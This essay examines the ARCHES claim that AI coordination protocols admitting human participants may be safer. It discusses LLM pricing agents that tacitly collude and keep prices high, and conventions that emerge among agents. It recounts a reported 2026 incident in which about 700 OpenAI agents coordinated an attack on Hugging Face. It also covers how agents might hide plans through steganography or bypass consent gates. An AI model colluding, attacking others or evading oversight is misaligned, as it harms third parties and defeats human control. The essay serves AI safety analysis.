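# Runaway coordination among AI systems and the case for human participants in coordination protocols

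## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

AI systems coordinate when they exchange messages, divide up work and decide together what to do. A coordination protocol is the set of rules they follow in doing this, whether engineers wrote the rules or the systems learned them in training. Some protocols allow a person to participate, reading and answering messages and acting as the other agents do, while others work only if every participant is a machine. The claim is that protocols that allow human participants may be a good deal safer in the long run. The concern behind this claim is runaway coordination, which is coordination among AI systems that sustains or strengthens itself and that people cannot redirect or stop in time.

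The claim comes from Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a report of more than a hundred pages on how AI research might help or hurt humanity's chances of survival. Critch worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and Krueger worked at the Mila institute in Montréal. The report covers twenty-nine research directions and includes a short passage on the possible side effects of each, because Critch and Krueger thought computer scientists seldom wrote about the harm their own work might do. The passage behind the claim is three sentences long and appears under Direction 13, "Rigorous coordination models".

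Direction 13 calls for better theory. Utility theory describes how a single agent uses its beliefs about the world, and a measure of how much it values each outcome, to pick the action with the best expected value. Critch and Krueger ask whether a comparable theory could cover a group of agents that serve one goal, with the agents' messages and norms written into the mathematics. Their motive is safety, because proving that a group of AI systems will stay under control requires exact definitions of its parts and how they interact. But the same theory would help engineers build groups that coordinate better, and that could go wrong.

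### Three sentences

Critch and Krueger write that research on coordination will lower the risk of extinction only if people apply it in a way that avoids "runaway coordination schemes between AI systems". They do not define "runaway", but they give examples elsewhere. A fleet of machines might pollute or use too much energy if it coordinates badly, and it might be able to bargain collectively with states or powerful corporations if it coordinates unexpectedly well. The worry therefore extends to successful coordination, which researchers in this area are trying to produce.

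Critch and Krueger write that ways of learning to coordinate that would let a person serve as one of the agents "may be considerably safer in the long run" than schemes that exclude humans. A protocol could qualify even when all its participants are machines, provided that a person could step in and the work would go on. Critch and Krueger don't say whether the safety would come from the person or from the restrictions that engineers must accept so that a person can take part.

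Their last sentence describes the state of the art in 2020, when methods did "not seem particularly suitable" for including people. The research they had just surveyed shows why. In one large family of methods, a single process trains all the agents together, and the agents then act separately. One team had treated the whole group as one neural network with narrow channels between its parts. Another had sent error signals backwards through the agents' messages during training, using the listener's mistakes to correct the speaker. A person cannot serve as a section of a neural network, and nobody can send an error signal back through a person's sentence. The survey also covered agents that learn separately, such as two programs playing the video game Pong as a team, but there too the partner was a program. Under a later research direction, Critch and Krueger make the general point that the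 process that trains the machine has no control over what the human believes or does, so the members of any mixed group learn separately.

The claim is best read as a conjecture. Critch and Krueger have to word it cautiously because they offer no theorem, experiment or worked case in which including a human participant averts a disaster. In their introduction, they also warn that their notes on side effects describe possible outcomes to avoid and are not forecasts.

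Critch and Krueger raise this concern in several places. Under Direction 12, on agents that can inspect one another's code, they worry that people might develop methods for AI systems to coordinate with each other but neglect methods for them to coordinate with humans. Under Direction 19, on machines that learn ethics, they warn of "runaway economies" of AI systems that cooperate well among themselves and leave people out. Their final direction is to find roles in which nobody would gain by replacing a person with a machine. Five months later, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch scored ten fields by how much they help humanity survive. He gave 2 out of 10 to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error alongside each other, and 6 to human-robot interaction. He classed the multi-agent field as "Zero-human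 / Multi-AI" and expected companies to use it mostly for fleets of fast-interacting machines. He thought even its more cooperative branch might make it easier for machines to collude without people. He called the scores entirely subjective, so they are evidence of little beyond his own beliefs.

### Delegation, and what could go wrong with it

Critch and Krueger treat the relation between people and AI systems as one of delegation, and they sort cases by whether one or several people delegate to one or several systems. A company or a ministry can count as one person if it is united enough to give a single set of instructions. Direction 13 concerns one such person or institution delegating to many systems. Critch and Krueger expect the numbers on both sides to grow quickly once one person can delegate safely to one powerful system, because outsiders will want a share of the control, the makers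 will want to sell copies, and rivals will build their own.

Not everyone accepts that this calls for a separate line of research. In the comments under Critch's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that if each AI system faithfully served its user, such systems could represent people in existing markets, firms and democracies. He asked what risk would then remain for technical work to remove. Critch answered that giving everybody a stronger and more loyal agent does not by itself make a society healthier, and might only bring about a bad outcome sooner. In his view, an AI system must also fit into society by being transparent and visibly fair to people other than its user. In Christiano's picture, AI systems do a great deal of bargaining with each other, and people are present only as their clients. If he is right that this can go well, it is less urgent to reserve a place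 for a person in the bargaining.

Critch and Krueger coined the term "prepotent" for AI systems that could cause an extreme outcome. An AI system is prepotent if using it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, and no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed that they should. Redirecting the change does not count as stopping it. The system need not be brilliant. A virus can kill a large animal without being smarter than it, because the virus only has to get past the immune system. CHAI's announcement *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”* (2020) briefly describes prepotence as weaker than superintelligence and likely to arrive before it.

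Critch and Krueger define an "AI system" as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whoever built them and whether or not the units cooperate. This is the most important detail for the question of coordination, because it means a group of modest programs can count as one prepotent system even if none of them would be prepotent alone.

Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system misaligned if it would make the Earth a place where humans cannot survive. They chose this low bar for alignment because people who agree on little else agree that extinction would be bad. A system that kept all of humanity alive in captivity would not count as misaligned. They still expect most prepotent systems to be misaligned unless their makers take great care, because humans need breathable air, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, and most ways of remaking the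 planet would spoil at least one of these.

They then classify the ways in which misaligned prepotent AI might come into use, according to what its developers knew and intended. They connect runaway coordination with four of them:

- **Type 1a, uncoordinated development:** no single team was responsible for building the system.
- **Type 1b, unrecognised prepotence:** one team was responsible, but it failed to see that the system was or would become unstoppable.
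- **Type 1c, unrecognised misalignment:** the team knew how powerful the system was, but failed to see that humanity could not survive it.
- **Type 1d, involuntary deployment:** the team knew both things, and the system went into use against its wishes, through an accident, a theft or the system's own actions.

There is also a Type 1e, in which the developers release the system on purpose. Critch and Krueger leave it out of the passage on coordination, presumably because coordination that someone starts in full knowledge of the result is not runaway. Type 1a seems the closest fit for systems with different owners. In their example, one group runs a powerful but incomplete system, and another group publishes an algorithm that happens to supply the missing ability. The system picks up the algorithm and becomes prepotent, although neither group built a prepotent system.

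All four types set a very high threshold. Critch and Krueger cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a sharp fall in American share prices that arose from competing trading algorithms interacting, as a warning about what automated systems can do to each other. The crash was nowhere near prepotence. Smaller episodes like this can show that coordination sometimes escapes its owners' control, but they don't establish the risks in the passage without a further argument.

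### The mathematics of a shared task

Critch and Krueger recommend the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, as a starting point for theory. Bernstein and colleagues introduced it in 2002. In a Dec-POMDP, several agents act in one world, and each sees only part of it. At every step, each agent receives its own observation and picks its own action. The actions jointly change the world, and the group earns a single reward. A solution gives each agent a rule for choosing actions based only on what that agent has seen and heard. The best solution earns the group the most reward over time.

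Suppose a hospital uses four AI purchasing agents, one each for gloves, saline, syringes and bandages. The glove agent sees the price and stock of gloves, but not the saline market. All four share a weekly budget and a single score, which rises when the wards have what they need and falls as spending goes up. If three agents stock up on bargains on Monday, there may be no money left for saline on Thursday, even if each purchase looked sensible to the agent that made it. So the agents send each other messages about prices, shortages and who should spend first.

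An agent in this format is anything that turns observations and messages into actions, so the hospital's human buyer qualifies. But including the buyer makes the problem harder to solve. A training program can adjust four software agents until their habits match, but it cannot adjust the buyer, whose habits are not known in advance and who may behave differently at the end of a long shift. The single reward also fits the buyer poorly, since the buyer may care about something it omits, such as keeping a reliable local supplier in business. Critch and Krueger mention variants in which the agents are uncertain about the reward. These are somewhat closer to the hospital's situation.

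### Participant, overseer, recipient

The buyer could have any of three roles in this hospital, and "keeping a human in the loop" might describe more than one of them.

As a **human participant**, the buyer is the fifth member of the protocol and is responsible for surgical implants. The four agents send the buyer messages, such as a request to delay implants for a week because saline is about to become expensive. The buyer can say no, offer half the sum, or ask why the glove agent needs so much. The agents have to take the answer into account because the budget will not balance without it.

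As a **human overseer**, the buyer does not take part in the coordination. The four agents handle implants as well, work out the whole order among themselves and submit it. The buyer reviews the order, approves or rejects it, and can switch the agents off.

The buyer might also be only a **recipient**, who finds the boxes on the loading dock and the invoice in the post.

A rough way to tell the roles apart is to imagine that the buyer goes on holiday. If the buyer is a participant, the agents are missing one member and cannot finish the plan as they normally would. If the buyer is an overseer, the agents arrive at the same order, but it waits for a signature. If the buyer is a recipient, someone else receives the delivery and nothing else changes.

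The hospital with an overseer therefore still runs an AI-only protocol. Only machines share information, make offers and reach agreement, and the buyer can reject an order only after they have settled on it. Suppose the bandage agent has learned in training to give way whenever the glove agent asks for money. The total looks reasonable every week, so the buyer signs, and the hospital slowly runs out of bandages. The overseer could discover this by reading the agents' messages, if they are readable and there is time. A human participant competing for the same budget would be more likely to encounter the problem, but might still not notice it.

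A person is a participant if the other agents receive that person's messages as they receive each other's, and adjust their own plans in response. The roles of participant and overseer can overlap. An overseer who sends an order back with reasons and a counter-offer, which the agents then answer, has begun to participate. One person can also hold both roles, with a place in the protocol and the power to shut the agents down.

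Critch and Krueger's phrase about serving as one of the coordinating agents describes a participant rather than an overseer. They do include overseers elsewhere in the report, in proposals for safe shutdown and for hierarchies with people at several levels. But read literally, their comparison counts even a well-supervised group of machines as excluding humans if no person could take a place in it. Someone might fairly object that a good overseer provides most of the safety with much less trouble, and the three sentences don't answer that objection.

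The distinction also applies to agents built on large language models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set 45 agents to look for security flaws in fifteen open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same instructions, and all of them shared a forum for coordinating and reviewing each other's findings. A separate agent, the arbiter, made the final decision on whether a reported flaw was both new and valid. Anthropic's staff designed the arrangement and studied its results, but in the set-up they describe, AI systems filled every role, including arbiter. A person could in principle take over as arbiter or join the forum. Someone who joined the forum would be a participant only if the other agents read their posts and changed what they did as a result.

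## How can coordination among AI systems escape human control, and has it happened?

Critch and Krueger did not describe a real case of runaway coordination, so it is not obvious what would count as one. By definition, the coordination must keep itself going, and people must be unable to stop it in time. This excludes a group of programs that would otherwise run forever but that somebody can switch off, as well as an unstoppable accident in which the programs were only getting in each other's way.

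*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such cases into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to work together, as when the hospital's four purchasing agents overspend their common budget. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. For example, two hospitals' agents might bid against each other for the last crate of saline until both have overpaid. Collusion is cooperation where people don't want it, such as in a market. The saline suppliers' agents would be colluding if they all kept their prices high.

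Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures. These include "destabilising dynamics", which covers feedback between systems that adapt to each other, and "emergent agency", in which a group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has. Miscoordination and conflict are both failures to cooperate, so runaway coordination should look most like collusion, although Critch and Krueger's worry extends well beyond markets.

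### Feedback at machine speed

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered in about fifteen minutes. That September, staff of the federal regulators for futures (the CFTC) and shares (the SEC) published their findings on this "Flash Crash" in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). They found no market manipulation. Their account starts with one firm that wanted to hedge, or protect itself against losses. It used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

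According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This rule makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. But suppose the market trades 100,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 9,000 in the next. If other programs buy those contracts and pass them back and forth, volume might climb to 200,000. The program would then sell 18,000, even though nobody new wants to buy.

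Something like this happened in the 2010 flash crash. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the first wave of sales from an automated selling program. After nine minutes they began selling aggressively too, which raised the volume and made the selling program sell faster. Three minutes later they were mostly trading with one another, because few other buyers remained. Official figures quoted in Mother Jones (2010) show that by 2:45 p.m. the selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth some $1.9 billion. By then, all the investors reducing their holdings had together sold more than 80,000, while those increasing theirs had bought only about 50,000. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these totals were respectively 13 and 10 times the usual amounts for that part of the day.

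At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and SEC staff slides (2010) date the rebound from this pause. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), said the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators' timeline supports its account. The selling program kept running until 2:51 while prices rose, so the recovery depended on buyers coming back rather than on switching the program off. The pause didn't prevent a second shortage of buyers, in individual shares, which began at about the same time.

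A computer triggered the five-second pause by applying a rule someone had written beforehand, when events were moving too fast for anyone to judge. Regulators then added more automatic halts. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that new SEC rules required a five-minute halt in any share whose price moved by 10 percent within five minutes. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. A five-minute halt gives a person enough time to read the news and make a decision.

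Whether a human participant would have prevented the crash depends on whose place the person took. Someone selling the 75,000 contracts by hand would probably have noticed the falling price and slowed down, but a price limit in the program would have had much the same effect without needing anyone's attention. A person in the place of a high-frequency trader could have done very little. The pause came only about four and a half minutes after these traders turned to selling, and in the last ninety seconds contracts changed hands far faster than anyone could follow.

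It is also doubtful that the programs were coordinating. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied records of individual E-Mini transactions from that day and the three days before, and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made the swings worse by how they responded to the selling. The programs had no shared plan and sent each other no messages apart from their orders. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, this looks like conflict made worse by destabilising dynamics, although "conflict" is a strong word for firms that were each following their normal routine. The Flash Crash shows a self-strengthening loop that people could not stop by hand, but it isn't a good example of AI systems working together.

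### High prices without an agreement

Pricing programs come closer to coordination. Sellers can keep prices high without ever discussing them if each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple programs can learn to do this. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates the reward from each action in each situation and updates the estimates by trial and error. They could not communicate, yet they consistently learned to charge more than competition would allow. When one cut its price, the others retaliated for a while and then gradually returned to the high price. The result held when the number of sellers changed or their costs differed.

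Q-learning programs need a long and costly training period, and competitors can exploit them, so it was unclear whether firms would ever use them this way. Language models need no such training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) put two language-model agents in charge of two competing firms, in a market model taken from Calvano and colleagues.

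The numbers in this model show why retaliation matters. Each unit costs 1 to make. Most buyers prefer the cheaper firm, but some stay with the more expensive one and some buy nothing. If each firm chooses the price that earns it the most in a single round, given what the other charges, both end up at about 1.47, the competitive price, and earn about 22 each. A single owner of both firms would charge 1.92, and each firm would earn about 34.

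At 1.92, however, each seller has a reason to cheat. The model's demand formula implies that a seller who cuts the price to 1.66 for one round, while the other stays at 1.92, earns about 41, a gain of about 7. If both then charge 1.47 for just one round, the cheater loses more than 11. Two sellers who expect this punishment can keep the price high without communicating, while customers, who have no part in the interaction, pay the higher price.

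Fish and colleagues told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit. They did not hint that it should cooperate or mention that its rival was a program. In every round an agent saw both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself in the previous round. They ran the experiment 42 times with GPT-4, for 300 rounds each time, using two versions of the instructions. The first told the agent not to take actions that would undermine profitability, and the second reminded it that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions. They averaged about 1.69 with the second version and were higher with the first, which also produced profits close to a monopolist's.

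To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Over 3,024 trials, the agents' prices were 0.039 higher on average. This small effect shows that the written worry about price wars helped cause the high prices. In February 2026, they repeated the basic experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that stressed profitability. The average price was 1.79, still about a fifth above the competitive level. Carlos Eduardo Veras Neves and Tanise Brandao Bussmann also obtained prices above the competitive level from uninstructed language-model agents in two-firm simulations, according to Stanford Law School's *New Article in Stanford Computational Antitrust*.

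AI pricing agents do not always keep prices high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested a harsher market, in which the goods are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. Older learning programs usually competed until prices were close to cost, though two copies of one common algorithm stayed near the highest permitted price. Language model agents kept prices high when they saw the full history, including the rival's prices, and set one price every round. They drifted towards the competitive price when they saw a summary, set a mix of prices every 25 rounds and faced copies of themselves.

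When Bichler and colleagues paired agents with different set-ups, one agent held its price high, which gave the other a price to undercut. The first agent occasionally dropped its price briefly to win customers, then raised it again. The prices never settled, but both could stay above cost. An inspector who read only the agents' instructions could miss this pattern, because it depended heavily on what the agents saw and how often they acted. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because it has a specific meaning in competition law.

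*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that such arrangements would survive among the varied sellers of a real market. If one agent cares more about immediate profit than the other, it has more to gain from cheating, and the high price is harder to sustain. Fish and colleagues' evidence partly contradicts this. When they paired agents with different instructions, prices still stayed above the competitive level, although the agent that stressed profitability charged less than it did against a copy of itself. The findings may differ because a difference in wording is milder than a difference in patience.

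The conditions for such behaviour already exist outside the laboratory. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites evidence that automated repricing is widespread on Amazon's marketplace, so programs often compete with other programs. It also describes an experiment in which firms run by language models with memory divided up markets without exchanging messages, each specialising in some of the goods. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which profit margins grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This is consistent with tacit collusion, but equally consistent with firms getting better at guessing what each customer would pay.

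A human participant might not help customers. Fish and colleagues discuss a study in which managers with strong cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while less skilled managers undercut their competitors and got into price wars. A capable manager who replaced one of the sellers might therefore keep prices high too. Requiring a manager to approve prices has the same weakness, because the manager benefits from high prices. Someone who represented the buyers would have better reasons to object, but competing sellers don't usually give customers a say in pricing.

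This is collusion in Hammond and colleagues' sense, and it sustains itself. Owners can stop it by switching off their agents, but they profit from leaving them on. Customers want lower prices but can't switch the agents off, and a competition authority would find no secret messages to use as evidence. In the experiments, nothing inside the market brought prices back down before the researchers ended the run.

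### Conventions nobody chose

Groups of agents can also settle on conventions that serve no one in particular. A convention is an arbitrary choice that works only because everyone makes the same one, such as which side of the road to drive on. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli reported in 2025 that populations of language models can develop social conventions without central coordination. Three researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) cite this experiment as one reason to fear that large groups of agents could start to collude, though collusion is a big step from sharing a convention.

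De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, tested coordination in a very simple setting. They gave half the agents in a group one meaningless label and the other half another. Then they picked one agent at a time, showed it the labels of all the others and asked which label it wanted to support. Most models followed the majority, even though the agents had no memory, earned nothing for agreeing and received no instruction to do so.

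De Marzo and colleagues found that nearly all the models fit one formula. Let *m* be the lead of label A over label B, as a share of the whole group. The probability that an agent picks A is then

*P*(*m*) = ½ [tanh(*βm*) + 1]

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function and *β* is the "majority force", the strength of the pull towards the more popular label. Suppose 30 of 50 agents support A, which makes *m* equal to 0.2. With a majority force of 1, the next agent picks A about 60 percent of the time. That is no more than A's present share, so the lead doesn't grow. With a majority force of 3, the agent picks A about 77 percent of the time. Each choice tends to widen the lead, and the wider lead pulls harder on the next agent. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which atoms line up with their neighbours.

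A growing majority may still fall short of full agreement, because a few agents keep switching at random. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that a group of *N* agents reaches unanimity quickly only if the majority force is above roughly half the natural logarithm of *N*, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models the force also weakens as the group grows, so each has a critical size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. By comparison, informal human groups seldom hold together beyond a couple of hundred people.

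All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. The critical size rose roughly exponentially with a model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, so newer models can probably agree in larger groups, though this is an extrapolation. The comparison with human groups is also loose. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) points out that people hold groups together with relationships, institutions and common goals, while these agents only looked at a list of choices.

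De Marzo told Öz that agents which are well behaved individually can end up "collectively misaligned" through conformity alone. His experiment with two labels can't show this, because neither label was worse than the other, but it hints at how it might happen. When De Marzo and colleagues named the options "yes" and "no", the models strongly preferred "yes", so the team used neutral letters instead and kept swapping them at random. Outside an experiment, options have meaningful names and nobody swaps them. A slight preference shared by every copy of a model could then give one option an early lead, and the majority force would pull the other agents toward it.

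One person holding out in such a group would have little influence. If one of 1,000 members is a person who insists on B while all the others support A, and the majority force is 4, each agent has about one chance in 3,000 of switching to B when its turn comes. The chance would be practically the same without the person, whose only real effect would be to prevent unanimity. Explaining why B is better might work, but the experiment didn't allow explanations. Several people holding out together would have more influence, and so would anyone who could change what the agents see.

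Hammond and colleagues' categories don't fit this case well. The researchers list norms and conventions among the possible remedies for miscoordination, because agents that share a habit can predict each other. A convention is a problem only when it harms someone and is too stable to change. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, the agreement strengthened itself, but nobody wanted to redirect it and nothing depended on the outcome. De Marzo called the finding "a basic ingredient" and said it did not show agents working together on complex tasks.

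### Coalitions nobody planned

In their Direction 15, Critch and Krueger proposed studying the relationships that form between AI systems. They warned that an unexpected coalition of AI systems could lead to a runaway loss of human power, and that even an expected one could be dangerous if human institutions failed to act together against it. These relationships are difficult to study partly because they are hard to classify. In one of their examples, Alice insists on checking a newsletter before her colleague Bob sends it out. She may distrust his judgement, or she may agree with every word and only want readers to know she approved it. Someone who saw only their actions could not tell whether they were rivals or partners, and the same problem arises with two programs.

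The closest thing to such a coalition so far appeared in July 2026. *What is an "AI swarm"?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and divided up work among themselves. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, another AI developer. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

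These agents coordinated in the full sense, exchanging messages and dividing up the work, and people did not stop them in time to protect Hugging Face. It is less clear that the coordination would have sustained itself for long, because OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it knew what had happened and still controlled the computers they ran on. Even so, this case meets more of the definition of runaway coordination than the others do. It fits collusion in Hammond and colleagues' scheme if the term is stretched beyond markets to any setting in which people did not want the agents to cooperate.

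Under Direction 15, Critch and Krueger hoped that powerful AI systems might keep each other in check if people understood the relationships between them well enough. About 500 of the 1,200 agents stayed out of the attack, and it went ahead anyway, so declining to join was not enough to check the others. By the same reasoning, a human participant who merely refused to help would have made little difference.

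A person inside the group might still have been useful as a witness, since the agents wrote largely in ordinary English phrases. Someone who saw a plan to attack another company could have raised the alarm days before OpenAI worked out what had happened. But reading 70,000 messages at one every ten seconds, without sleep, would take a person eight days. Unless the agents had to address their plans to that person, he or she could easily have missed the important messages. A human overseer with good search tools might have found them sooner, and a secure test environment would have made the need for a human witness less urgent.

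The experts who spoke to CBS News disagreed about how significant the incident was. Krueger, who by then led Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, compared the agents to a colony of bees that might be "better viewed as having one single mind". This resembles what Hammond and colleagues call emergent agency. It also matches the broad definition of an AI system that Krueger and Critch used in 2020, under which many separate programs can count as one system. Matt Chessen of the research organisation RAND thought such attacks showed that the agents' abilities had grown faster than people's capacity to monitor and supervise them. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity staff, was calmer. He expected people to keep control by deciding who has access to the technology and regulating its use.

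Testing has so far done little to reveal coalitions before they form. Hammond and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact in use. The SIPRI researchers found that no arrangement requires or even enables laboratories to test how their agents behave with those of other companies. The July agents all came from one company, which makes them easier to test together. Critch and Krueger had already warned that building groups of AI systems first and studying their relationships afterwards would become less and less safe.

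### Ordinary failures?

A sceptic can explain each of these cases without assuming a new kind of danger. In 2010, a firm used a badly designed selling rule. Fish and colleagues told their agents to pursue long-run profit, which has always given sellers a reason to avoid price wars. Language models continue patterns, including a list in which most names appear beside the letter A. Krueger himself told CBS News that OpenAI had removed the July agents' usual guardrails for a test. On this reading, the remedies are familiar, and coordination protocols don't need human participants. Exchanges need circuit breakers, competition authorities need better tools, and companies that test dangerous abilities need stronger containment.

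The sceptic is largely right about how the trouble began, but the explanation works less well for how it grew. The selling program of 2010 sped up because other programs were trading with each other. A pricing agent cannot keep its price high for long if its rival undercuts it every round. The growing lead in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment requires more than one agent. The July incident is harder to judge, since a single agent might also have attacked Hugging Face, though presumably with less effect. In the market cases at least, someone who inspected the programs one at a time could have found nothing wrong with any of them and missed the problem.

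Ordinary causes don't count against Critch and Krueger's argument either, because runaway coordination as they describe it can result from divided responsibility or a team's misjudgement, without any malicious machine. The sceptic's strongest point is that none of these cases came close to prepotence. The Flash Crash ended after a five-second pause, and OpenAI could contain its agents once it knew about them. Predicting a group of systems that all of humanity couldn't stop requires assumptions about future abilities that these cases don't establish.

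Expert opinion is only a loose guide to how likely the larger harms are. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. The specialists rated 24 risks, including the risk from interacting AI agents. They did not place that risk among the five most severe, which included dangerous capabilities, competition between developers and the concentration of power. But they gave each of the 24 more than a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical precautions.

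Saeri and colleagues present these figures as a summary of beliefs, not as measured frequencies. The specialists also answered more than half a year before the July incident. The threshold for a catastrophe was far below extinction, and a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to meet it. The SIPRI researchers put the cost of the quarter-hour Flash Crash of 2010 at about $1 trillion, so it would have qualified if temporary losses had counted.

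## Why might a human participant make coordination safer?

Critch and Krueger claim that a protocol that allows a human participant may be safer, but they don't explain why. A reader can infer five reasons: the agents' messages have to stay understandable to a person, the pace has to leave a person time to act, the person knows things about what people want, the person can refuse consent, and someone is accountable afterwards. Most of these ideas appear in ARCHES under other research directions, but Critch and Krueger never combine them into one argument.

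The closest thing to a published list of reasons is in a legal paper, *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), which describes nine roles that a regulator might want a person to play in an automated decision. These include correcting mistakes, slowing the process down, stopping it in an emergency and bearing the liability. Some roles, such as keeping someone employed, have nothing to do with better decisions. *Humans in the Loop* discusses cases like an agency accusing someone of benefit fraud, and does not apply the roles to groups of AI agents, as this section does.

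### Room for a person, and a person in the room

A protocol that could admit a person limits what the agents can learn, even when no person is taking part. Suppose the hospital's buyer goes on leave for a month and a fifth program handles implants, under rules that let the buyer return any morning. The other four agents can't settle into a private code, or into exchanges that finish in milliseconds, because either would break down when the buyer came back. But nobody looks at this week's order while the buyer is away. Once the buyer returns, a person also judges the particular plan at run time.

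Limits on learning don't take up anyone's working time, and they make it easier for people to take over. Critch and Krueger point out that simply stopping a machine can be dangerous, such as when it is flying an aircraft, so a safe shutdown usually means handing the job to someone else. A protocol that a person can join already provides part of that handover.

The limits need enforcing, though, since agents that never interact with a person have no incentive to remain able to work with one. Critch and Krueger suggest that a person might occasionally read the messages between two machines and penalise them heavily for any that make no sense. The penalty must be large enough to offset how rarely it is applied. In a hypothetical case where a private code gains the agents one point per message and a person reads one message in a thousand, the agents score better with clear language only if the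 penalty exceeds 1,000 points.

Critch and Krueger also warn that an institution could have a system that people can read but not employ enough people to read it, perhaps to save time or avoid accountability. The research that made the system readable would then mostly make the machines more capable. The same could happen if a protocol includes a place for a human and nobody fills it.

### What each reason assumes

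If people must be able to follow the agents' messages, they can find out what the agents are planning. Critch and Krueger compare this to rules that make companies keep auditable records, which make corruption harder but don't end it. This assumes that the messages state the agents' real plans. Agents might use steganography, hiding information in innocent-looking text. Training that rewards messages people like could also produce messages that please people but mislead them. Even honest messages help only if someone reads them. OpenAI's July agents wrote mostly in plain English, yet the company was slow to trace the attack to them. Reading messages also wouldn't help with agents like the pricing agents that Fish and colleagues tested, which sent each other none.

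The argument about pace goes back at least to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Critch and Krueger quote. He warned in 1960 that people and fast machines work on different time scales and do not easily "gear together". A protocol that waits for a person's reply narrows the gap. If every exchange in the 2010 crash had left thirty seconds for a reply, the fast traders would have had time for only nine exchanges between starting to sell and the automatic pause. The argument assumes that waiting does no damage, which is false for a hospital that has run out of saline. It also assumes that the delay comes before the actions that matter, but agents could wait between messages and then do something irreversible in an instant. A timer could impose the same delay, so this is mainly an argument for slow protocols, and a person adds something only by using the time.

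A person's knowledge of what people want is harder to replace with a timer. Crootof and colleagues describe a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment and assumes that blood transfusions are available if needed. For a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, the estimate is wrong, and a doctor who knows the patient would correct it. They add that people can't always put this kind of knowledge into code. For the knowledge to help, the person must know something relevant that the agents don't, the agents must act on it, and it must concern the right people. A manager in a pricing protocol, for example, may know exactly what the firm wants and have no interest in what its customers want. The gap in knowledge may also shrink, because ARCHES itself proposes research on machines that infer human preferences and beliefs, and an agent that had already worked out the buyer's wishes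 would learn little by asking.

Critch and Krueger illustrate consent with a doctor who is sure that a patient should have an anaesthetic and expects him to refuse, but must still ask. A right to refuse can give one person more influence than argument or example would. The July attack went ahead even though many agents stayed out of it, but a plan that needs a person's consent has to wait for it. This safeguard requires that the person recognise a bad plan, that the agents have no way around the refusal, and that doing nothing be safe. Critch and Krueger describe a case where doing nothing is unsafe, in which an AI system that manages a city's electricity lets one person decide to shut it down.

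An overseer can also withhold consent at an approval gate, where an agent must wait for a person's permission before it acts. But a participant can object earlier, while the plan is still changing.

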